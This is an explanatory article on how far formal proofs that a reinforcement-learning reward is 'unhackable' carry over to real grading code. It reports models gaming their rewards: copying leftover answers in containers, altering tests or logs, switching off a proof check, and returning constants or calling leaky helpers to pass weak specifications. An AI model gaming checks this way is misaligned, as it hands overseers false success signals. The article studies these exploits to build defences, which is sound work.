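# Proofs that a reward cannot be hacked, and what they guarantee once the reward is running code

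## Rewards, exploits and proofs about programs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it heavily for programming and mathematics, where a computer can do the scoring. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. A formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer has checked, can rule out some ways of hacking a reward. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the scoring software, and training runs the software itself, so anyone who builds or judges a "provably unhackable" reward needs to know how much of the guarantee carries over.

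### How a grader produces a reward

Most coding tasks start from real bugs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers take a public code repository, reset it to its state before a past fix, and give the AI system the bug report. They withhold tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The system is called an agent because it runs commands and edits files over many steps. It works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes, and each attempt is called a rollout. At the end, the agent submits an artifact, typically a patch (a list of changes to the code). The grader, the program that computes the reward from the submission, applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. A parser turns the printed test results into counts, and the trainer receives a reward, often 1 if every required test passed and 0 otherwise.

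In *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the reward as r(x, τ) = V(s), where x is the task, τ is the rollout, V is the task's grader and s is the state of the repository when the agent stops. The reward depends only on s, however the agent reached it. Du and colleagues conclude that the learning signal is only as trustworthy as the container and the grader.

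Other tasks replace the tests with a different check. For theorem proving, this is a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. For mathematics questions with short answers, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the AI company's first open-weight model, describes a grader that extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a reference answer using SymPy, an algebra library. The code that Reflection started from had a parsing bug that converted the text into the wrong kind of algebraic object, so it sometimes accepted wrong answers and rewarded them. Reflection fixed this by sending symbolic and numeric answers to different converters.

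The reward path includes more than the grader. It is everything that can affect the score, from what the agent can read and change to the number the trainer receives. Developers protect it by blocking ways to score without doing the task. Reflection first ran the agent and the grader in one runtime, found this generally not robust to reward hacking, and separated them. It also uses a second language model to review coding solutions that pass their tests, and this model can cancel the pass before the reward reaches training. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a user account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, takes the grade from the grader's own output, so a file the agent has altered cannot replace it.

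### A documented case

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that included CodeWorld, where the agent must build a software feature from a written description. Some of the containers still held copies of the finished code among build outputs and archived packages, and the agents found and copied them. In one early run this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. The grader worked correctly, since the submitted code was correct and passed the tests, but the assumption that the container held no copy of the answer was false. Zhang and colleagues removed the copies they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

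Such a habit spreads because of how training compares attempts. Zhang and colleagues run each task eight times and subtract from each attempt's reward the average of the other seven. Suppose one attempt copies the answer and scores 1, while seven honest attempts fail and score 0. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the copy and 0 − 1/7, about −0.14, for each honest attempt, so the update makes copying more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. On hard tasks, an exploit can therefore be the only thing the algorithm has to learn from. In one CodeWorld experiment, 82.66% of the tasks had no success in eight screening attempts.

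*Coding or Cheating?* lists several known patterns besides copying: changing or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal of success.

### What a proof about a program covers

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what security proofs deliver to users, defines a proof as a mechanised, logically sound argument that establishes properties of a formal model of a system. The formal core is the simplified part of the system that someone has described mathematically and proved a theorem about.

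Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 if a submission passes all n tests, and 0 otherwise. The formal core takes a list t₁, …, tₙ, with each entry 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. It computes the total T = t₁ + … + tₙ and gives a reward of 1 exactly when T = n. The theorem is that the reward is 1 if and only if every test passed. The one-line proof is that no entry exceeds 1, so the total can reach n only if no entry is 0. No submission can refute the theorem, because it is about lists of numbers and not about submissions, files or processors.

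The real grader is a program that opens a log file, counts the lines marked as passed, compares the count with n and writes out a reward. Refinement is a proof that the abstract model allows every behaviour of the concrete program. For this proof, a log file represents a list when the log has exactly one result line per test and line i records a pass exactly when tᵢ = 1. The engineer then shows that after the program has read k lines, its counter equals t₁ + … + t_k. This holds before the first line, when both sides are zero, and each further line preserves it. At the end, the counter therefore equals T, and the program outputs the same reward as the model. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), a study of verified memory isolation, explains that refinement lets results proved on the abstract model transfer to the implementation.

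Refinement catches real bugs. Suppose the code's counter has only 8 bits, so it returns to zero after 255. The model's total keeps rising, so the refinement proof fails at the 256th pass. In a variant that counted failures and gave full reward when the count was zero, the same bug would give full reward to a submission that failed exactly 256 tests, even though the theorem about the model would still be true.

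The refinement proof does not rule out two other faults. The first occurs if the submitted code can write to the log. The log may then show passes for tests that failed, so the program gives the wrong reward even though it counts the log's entries correctly. This is an abstraction gap, a difference between the model and the real system that the theorem does not cover. The second occurs if the grader takes n from the log and the build crashes before any test runs. T and n are then both zero, and the grader gives a reward of 1. The theorem still holds, since all of the zero tests passed, so the fault is in the specification, the formal statement of the property that the engineer proved. *Multi-step SWE* guards against this fault in practice by giving zero whenever the build fails or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

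Hardware can also behave differently from the model used in a proof. Row-hammer attacks exploit faults in memory chips to change one memory cell by accessing its neighbours. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack on a verified system does not disprove the theorem about it. The model assumes that only a write to a cell can change it, and the chip violates that assumption.

### The trusted base

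The trusted base is all the software, hardware and assumptions that must be correct for the theorem to hold for the real system. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to work by Rushby in 1981. Its examples are the formal models themselves, components that nobody has modeled (such as the operating system), and the tools that check the proofs. For the small grader, the trusted base includes at least the test runner that wrote the log, the file system, the compiler, the processor and the proof checker.

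The best-documented trusted base belongs to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof connecting its specification to its C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels. The proofs also assume that the logic is consistent and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly.

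The trusted base of a proof, the list of things it assumes to be correct, can shrink. The original proof in *seL4* assumed a correct compiler. On some processor architectures, automatic tools now check the compiled machine code against the C code, so the proof no longer has to assume that the compiler and linker are correct. The developers regard the list as an asset, because a reader who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

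### The links between a proof and a reward

For a theorem to count as a claim about a reward in use, all of the following must hold.

1. The wanted property: the designers know what they want the reward to measure, such as a correct repair of a bug. Passing the tests is an approximation to it.
2. The specification expresses that property. It must not be vacuous, that is, satisfied without constraining anything that matters.
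3. The model includes every feature of the reward path that can change the score, for example who can write to the log.
4. The source code refines the model.
5. The compiler and runtime carry out the source code as the definition of the programming language requires.
6. The arithmetic of the machine agrees with that of the proof. Machine integers can wrap round and floating-point numbers are rounded, whereas the numbers in a model are usually exact.
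7. The proof checker accepts no proof of a false statement. An error that lets one through is a soundness bug, and designers try to confine the danger to a small central part of the checker, its kernel.
8. The operating system and hardware keep the agent's processes away from the grader and execute instructions as documented.
9. The outside world matches what the proof assumes about it: no answer sits on a reachable website, and no person or outside service changes the score.

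A break in any one of these links is enough to produce a false reward. Each later section covers one or more of them, beginning with the exact meanings that "unhackable" can have in a theorem.

### Two views of what the proof buys

Some hold that a proof makes the attack surface small enough to defend. Klein, explaining the seL4 proof to non-specialists in 2009, said that it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and that an attacker would have to look among the assumptions. The record since then supports this, as the seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the proof was finished in 2009. An engineer with a comparable proof for a log parser could stop rereading the parser and spend the time on the container and the tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also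 says that formal verification gives unusually clean correctness signals for training, provided the surrounding software exposes them at the right level of detail.

Others expect models in training to learn to exploit whatever the proof leaves out, and the seL4 record gives this view some support too. Over the same years, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. In training, the model's own updates drive the search for such defects. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model that must write verified programs can raise its reward by changing what the verifier checks. It can reduce what the program must guarantee to something trivial, narrow the permitted inputs to exclude the difficult ones, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026)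 report a theorem-proving run that earned full reward, even though its grader ran in isolation, because the submitted files contained a setting that switched off the check the grader relied on. Reflection had to update its judge's instructions during training as the model discovered new hacks.

These views are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about whether the remainder is small, completely listed and defended by other means. The remainder can sometimes be made smaller. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* fixes the specification before the attempt begins and requires the submitted program's specification to match it exactly, which catches any clause the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added.

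It is harder to list everything a proof leaves out. In November 2012 the seL4 team completed a proof about information flow and warned in writing that the proof could miss hidden channels through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on the platform for which the team had verified the kernel. The team had not known of it, and went on to search for others by reasoning over a fuller model of the processor. One person was enough to find that channel. Beam's training ran more than 100 million rollouts, and an algorithm of this kind reinforces whatever scores, including any exploit it finds.

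## Stating the theorem: what "unhackable" can mean

A developer who calls a reward "provably unhackable" may have proved any of three different claims. A value claim is that raising the reward in use never lowers the reward the designers wanted. An incentive claim is that adding a bonus to a reward does not change which behaviour is best. A channel claim is that nothing except the submission affects the score that reaches the trainer.

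### Value claims

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward that the designers want the true reward and the one they train on the proxy. By their definition, two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

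J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Ties do no harm, so a proxy may give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ.

Their first example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, the reward and the true value never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so this reward is unhackable. This holds only if the robot always cleans the same rooms, and fails if it may choose at random.

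A proxy reward can be unhackable on a few policies but hackable once an agent can mix them. Suppose a coding grader gives one point if the code builds and a second if every test passes, while the designers would also give credit for a partial repair. Policy A always submits code that builds but repairs nothing, B always makes half the repair, and C always makes all of it. Their true returns are 1, 2 and 3, and their proxy returns are 1, 1 and 2. No policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another, so the proxy is unhackable on these three policies. Now suppose an agent acts like A on 60% of its attempts and like C on the other 40%. Its proxy return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and its true return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. B has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2, so the mixture has a higher proxy return than B but a lower true return. If the share of C is w,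 the mixture has a proxy return of 1 + w and a true return of 1 + 2w, so the same reversal occurs for every w between 0 and ½.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy and every small change to that policy's action probabilities. If a pair of rewards is unhackable on that set, then either the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

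The proof is shortest for policies with memory, because these include every mixture in which the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. Take an unhackable pair of nontrivial rewards, and let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return of π_λ on each reward increases linearly from its minimum to its maximum. So for any policy π, there are unique values α and β such that π has the same return as π_α on the first reward and the same return as π_β on the second. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than π on the first reward and a lower return on the second, which would make the pair hackable. The same argument rules out α > β. So α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies in the same order. Policies without memory need a longer argument, but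 the result is the same.

Ignoring policies that a good training algorithm would never produce does not avoid the theorem. Skalse and colleagues show that it still applies to the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, because each contains an open set. But a single network cannot represent every policy, and on an infinite set with no open subset, a pair of rewards may be hackable or unhackable. In the coding example, if the agent can mix A only with B, every mixture has a proxy return of 1 and the pair remains unhackable. Allowing mixtures of A and C makes the pair hackable.

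If the agent can produce a correct submission that passes and a wrong one that fails, a pass/fail grader is unhackable over all policies exactly when it passes every correct submission and no others. A value claim about such a grader is therefore a claim that its tests are right. To see why, consider a policy that tosses a coin between those two submissions, which has proxy return ½ and true return ½. If another wrong submission passes, a policy that always submits it has proxy return 1 and true return 0. Switching to that policy from the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable. If a correct submission fails, a policy that always submits it has proxy return 0 and true return 1, and switching from that policy to the coin toss also raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

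#### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent. They required only that two of the policies differ in their visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition from wrong rewards to wrong models of the environment. It also adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line, which the original proof had used without stating.

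The return is a weighted sum of the visit counts, with the rewards as weights. If the counts lie on a line, each policy has a position c on it, and its return is a + ck, where a and k depend only on the reward function. A second reward function ranks the policies identically if its k has the same sign as the first's, reverses the ranking if the sign is opposite, and makes all the policies tie if its k is 0, so no useful proxy is left. The coding example avoids this because A and B tie on the proxy while C scores higher, which cannot happen on a line.

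When the counts do not lie on a line, the proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. At some point on the path, two policies that had different returns under the true reward must have equal returns. The first reward function where this happens has not yet reversed the order of any two policies, so it is unhackable with respect to the true reward. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies, but a language model that samples its answers is not deterministic.

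Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against a proxy, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. They also note that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. One remedy they suggest is to ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance. This would not help much in the coding example. When w is close to zero, the mixture barely beats B on the proxy and loses almost a whole point of true return, so the tolerance would have to be a full point.

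#### Bounds relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare policies with a single base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, instead of setting a condition that all policies must meet. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on the behaviour the designers have in mind. Their definition therefore requires a correlation r > 0 between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. Automated cars trained to maximise it learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

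Let G be the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward, and G′ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

G ≥ (G′ − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the new visit frequency to the old, averaged over what the new policy visits, minus 1.

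The derivation of the bound starts by writing the standardised proxy, under the base policy, as r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error term with mean 0 and variance 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a new policy can raise the mean of this error term by at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution, √(1 − r²) · √χ², from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

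With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the lower limit for the same proxy gain is (0.9 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.375, which does not rule out hacking.

The bound is weakest for rare exploits. Suppose the base policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and the trained policy uses it in half of its attempts. The exploit alone raises χ² to about 2,500, so with r = 0.8 the term to subtract is about 30. With a pass/fail grader and a 10% pass rate under the base policy, the proxy gain is at most 3 standard deviations, far less than 30, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the base policy never uses the exploit, the theorem does not apply, because it requires that the base policy sometimes visit everything the trained policy visits.

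Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return. Without a penalty, the true reward fell below that of the base policy in all five of their test environments. In one environment, which trained a language model on a learned model of human preferences, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the √χ² penalty it rose to 16.94, compared with 16.81 under the penalty developers normally use. These figures are for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A designer couldn't use the true reward to choose the strength, and would also have to estimate r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same definition, also treats the true reward as hidden from the agent.

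### Incentive claims

Reward shaping means adding an auxiliary reward, such as credit for progress toward a goal, to speed up learning. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point (recounted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

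Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′, pay

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted at the same discount when it leaves. If Φ is bounded and the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gets the same total from the bonus.

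If two states have potentials 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the bonus for moving up is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the bonus for moving back is 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second bonus comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the loop's total is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the bonus were instead 0.9 for moving up and 0 for moving back, an agent that looped forever would get a total discounted reward of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), about 4.74.

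The same loop, started from the upper state, has a discounted sum of −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. An agent that stays in the upper state instead receives −0.1 at every step. Over an endless run, looping and staying both have a discounted total of exactly −1, which is −Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, warns against the stronger claim that loops generate no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

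The theorem holds for every environment, every original reward and every policy. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that a designer who knows only that certain moves are impossible is still limited to potentials, provided that the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves it makes.

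Two conditions matter for anyone who implements this.

- **The end of an episode.** When a rollout stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. If Φ is the share of visible tests that pass, an agent that goes from 0 to 1 in one step and stops keeps a bonus of 0.9. The usual repair is to set Φ to zero in every final state, so that stopping costs as much as stepping back down and the total returns to 0.
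- **A potential that changes during training.** Bahrpeyma sets out a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that permits this, so long as the version of Φ that prices an arrival also prices the next departure. Suppose the agent arrives in a state when its potential is 1, and an update lowers the potential to 0.5 before the departure is priced. The round trip from a state with potential 0 then earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trainers that store old steps and recompute only half of each bonus with a newer potential break the cancellation in the same way.

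Rounding and clipping can break it as well, even when the formula in the code is correct.

A shaping bonus changes the return by the same constant for every policy, so the rewards with and without it are equivalent and therefore unhackable with respect to each other. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an unhackable proxy as one that equals the true reward up to scaling, which is slightly too narrow because a shaping term can also be added.

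But the guarantee is only relative to the original reward. If an agent earns that reward by passing tests and can pass them by deleting the hard ones, deleting them is as good a policy after shaping as before. Proving that a progress bonus has the potential form shows that the bonus adds no new exploits, but all the existing ones remain.

### Channel claims

Security researchers have long studied how to prove that one part of a system cannot affect another. SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory of noninterference, explains it as follows: one part of a system is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other part sees later. For a grader, the agent is the first part and the trainer is the second, with one permitted exception, the submission itself. Write sub(ω) for what the agent submits in a run ω, and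 rew(ω) for the reward that reaches the trainer. The claim is that, for any two runs ω and ω′ on the same task with the same hidden tests,

if sub(ω) = sub(ω′), then rew(ω) = rew(ω′).

The reward depends only on the task, the tests and the submission. If the grader uses random numbers or measures speed on a busy machine, the random numbers or the machine's load are also inputs, and the proof must show that the agent cannot influence them.

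Showing a violation requires two runs. Suppose two agents submit the same faulty patch, and the second also alters the log from which the grader counts passed tests. If the first gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 1, something other than the patch has affected the reward. A single run with an undeserved reward doesn't show this, because every run with that patch might get the same reward.

The proof also depends on what the designers define as the submission. If they define it as the entire container, an altered test runner inside the container is part of the submission, so the claim can hold even when the agent rewrites its own tests. Defining the submission more narrowly, such as a list of changes to named source files, gives a stronger guarantee.

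Zheng and colleagues model this kind of claim in the formal core of *BenchShield*, which is written in TLA+, a language for describing systems that move between states. The model follows a run from setup through the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, the computation of the outcome and the collection of the reward. It sorts resources by who controls them and records events such as undeclared state entering the computation or a reward arriving from an untrusted source. A program then searches every state of the finite model. Safe configurations must never reach a bad state, and deliberately unsafe ones should produce a trace that shows the failure. At least one honest run must also be able to finish, because a system that never gave a reward would also satisfy the claim. They add that these checks validate the model, not the actual benchmark software or its isolation.

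Even a correct channel proof does not show that the reward's values match the true reward. The true reward does not appear in the claim, so the proof would still hold if the true reward were replaced with its opposite. A grader that gives one point per line of code satisfies noninterference. So would a grader with the flaw that Zheng and colleagues found, in which a setting in the submission switched off the proof check, because every run that made the same submission would have earned the same reward.

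*RSI-Forge* (2026), a system that turns research papers into tasks for AI agents, has separate defences for the two problems. Before the submitted code runs, its evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk. A model then checks the code against the task's rules and gives zero to any submission that breaks them, however well it performed. This second check is still needed even if the code cannot access the test data.

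Copied answers are a harder case. The copying agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments submitted patches that an honest agent could also have written. A reward computed only from the submission cannot favor the honest agent, and noninterference guarantees that both agents get the same reward. Ruling out copying takes a claim in the opposite direction, that changing the hidden answers does not change anything the agent sees while it works. *RSI-Forge* applies the same idea to scores by withholding results on the hidden tests until the agent has finished.

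In principle, a single value claim could cover tampering as well. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function can penalise every form of tampering if the model's states record the effects. The model would then have to include the log, the container, the file permissions and anything else an agent might reach. A channel proof narrows the problem by showing that the reward depends only on the submission. The designers then need to check only which submissions the grader accepts. If it accepts exactly the correct ones, every run gets the correct reward for its submission.

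| Claim | Ranges over | Guarantees | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Every pair of policies in a stated set | A higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return | Whether training stays inside that set, and whether the software computes the proxy |
| Incentive | Every environment, original reward and policy | The bonus does not change how policies rank | Whether the original reward measures the right thing |
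| Channel | Every pair of runs with the same task, tests and submission | Both runs get the same reward | Whether the submission deserves it, and how the agent produced it |

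## Checking that the proved property is the wanted one

A proof establishes what its specification states, which may not be what the designers wanted. This matters most when the grader is a program verifier, because every program that meets the specification then earns the reward. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an overview of how to turn requirements into specifications, points out that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what was intended. Tools can still find many errors in specifications.

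### Errors in specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has a precondition ("requires"), which limits the inputs, and a postcondition ("ensures"), which the output must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition on every permitted input. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two sets. P contains the input-output pairs that the program can produce, and S contains the pairs that the specification allows. Verification proves that P lies inside S but does not limit the size of S, so if S contains every possible pair, every program passes.

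The first example below is vacuous. It simplifies a task that one training experiment used to test its model, a packing problem whose specification asked only for a non-negative answer:

```
solve(n, k, sizes) returns answer
    requires  the input is valid
    ensures   answer ≥ 0
{ return 0 }
```

The program verifies, although 0 does not solve the packing problem. The second example is leaky, meaning that the specification contains the answer:

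```
area_left(a, b) = a·b − a − b + 1

solve(a, b) returns answer
    requires  a and b are valid
    ensures   answer = area_left(a, b)
{ return area_left(a, b) }
```

If a specification includes a helper function that contains the formula, a model can write a correct program by calling that helper. This is fine for someone who only wants working software, but a reward meant to measure whether the model can find the formula now measures only copying. Marking the helper as "ghost" in Dafny stops compiled code from calling it, but a model could still copy the formula out by hand.

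Other specifications miss cases. A precondition that requires a non-empty list leaves the program free to do anything with an empty one. Postconditions often cover only one direction of a claim. Huang and colleagues examined a search method whose reference specification required a match to exist whenever the method reported one. A method that always reported "not found" would satisfy it. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) found the same error in a specification labelled strong in its benchmark. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both input arrays, but did not require every shared element to appear in the result.

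Stubs are another source of error. Engineers who verify large programs often replace a function with a stub, a short stand-in that is easier to reason about. If the stub omits something the real function does, the theorem applies to the program with the stub and may not hold for the one that runs.

### A verifier as the reward

In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan used Dafny's verifier to supply the reward for training a model with 7 billion parameters. Tan trained it on 618 programming tasks and held out 265 for validation. A program earned 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating. It earned 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The check compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected constructs that make Dafny skip a proof.

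The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. These averages include the 0.1 awards, so they can be higher than the share of programs that verified. If a share v of programs earned full reward, the average is at most v + 0.1(1 − v), so v was at least 53% when the average was 0.581.

Tan then read the model's programs for the five validation tasks that the software had logged throughout training. The programs had become short and repetitive, and three patterns explained the rewards:

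- Where the postcondition was weak, the model returned a constant.
- Where the specification contained a helper that computed the answer, the model called the helper.
- Where it could do neither, it wrote programs that compiled without verifying, which still earned 0.1.

Tan calls this specification hacking. The cheating check missed the constants and helper calls because the model had left the specifications unchanged and Dafny had correctly verified the programs. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the total reward came from such programs.

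Tan cleaned the data by having another language model rate every Dafny task in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the written problem, and leakage. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed, but only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run did. Some of the others failed because they were too easy, so the 71% failure rate is not an error rate. On the filtered tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The better specifications had also made rewards rarer, which left the algorithm less to learn from.

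In a later run, the share of tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% at the end of the previous run, but that comparison is less fair because the later run used a model with 30 billion parameters, gave it up to four attempts with the verifier's error messages, and counted verified tasks instead of averaging rewards.

Stricter penalties for cheating would not have prevented this problem. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only against an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. The environment also counts what has to be proved before the attempt begins, so a model gains nothing by setting itself easier proof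 steps. These rules penalize changing the specification, but both programs in the pseudocode above leave it unchanged, so they would get a top score.

### Rewarding a model for writing specifications

The risk of proving the wrong property is greater when the model writes the specification, as in *SpecRL*. The model receives a finished Dafny program without its specification and has to write one that verifies. If verification were the whole reward, the model could always earn it by writing "ensures true".

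Huang and colleagues therefore test each specification on wrong outputs. Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program, the program runs on them, and a language model changes the outputs to plausible wrong values. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong values include 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test pairs an empty list with the output 99, although the program returns −1. The specification should reject all four wrong outputs.

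A specification earns 0.05 if the software can extract it from the model's answer, another 0.15 if it compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Suppose the specification requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every element. It rejects only one of the four wrong outputs, the 3, so it earns 0.50 + 0.50 × ¼ = 0.625. If it drops the precondition and also requires the result for a non-empty list to be one of the list's elements, it rejects three of the four and earns 0.875.

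Huang and colleagues added two rules against reward hacking. The first gives zero to any answer that contains an "assume" statement or alters the program. This excludes proofs that assume their conclusion and stops the model from replacing the program with one that is easier to specify. The second gives zero to trivial specifications such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Without this rule, training would favour "ensures true", which would earn 0.50 for verifying, over a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify, which would earn 0.20. The second rule does not exclude every weak specification. "The result is at least −1" is not literally trivial, but it rejects none of the four wrong outputs and would earn 0.50 unless the rule recognised it.

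As a further safeguard, rejecting wrong outputs counts only once a specification has verified. This excludes specifications that reject everything, including the program's real behaviour. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning began.

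Even with all the safeguards, the specifications remained weak. On a separate set of contest programs, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before this training. On the same set, 10.4% of its answers passed verification.

### Specification errors in verified Amazon code

People who write specifications by hand make similar mistakes. Amazon's cloud division maintains aws-c-common, a C library that its security software relies on. The developers wrote 169 small proofs for it. Each is C code that sets up inputs, calls a function and asserts something about the result. A tool then searches for any execution, up to a size limit, that violates the assertion. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent adapting these proofs to other tools. It reports several bugs in the specifications but no new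 ones in the library.

Amazon's method relied on code review and on coverage reports, which show the lines a proof executes. One proof contained an assertion that could never run, because its author had joined two incompatible conditions with "and" instead of "or". The coverage report marked the line as unexecuted, but apparently nobody acted on it, and the error remained for at least two years. Priya and colleagues explain that coverage has no clear passing threshold, since some lines are unreachable for good reasons.

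A second error was in a line that did run, so coverage could not have revealed it. A proof about multiplication was supposed to assert that the function reports an error only when the product is too large for 64 bits, but the assertion checked the sum instead of the product. To save time, the author had also restricted one of the two numbers to 0 or the largest 64-bit value, and the wrong assertion happens to hold for those values. It would have failed with both numbers equal to 2³², because their product is too large but their sum is not.

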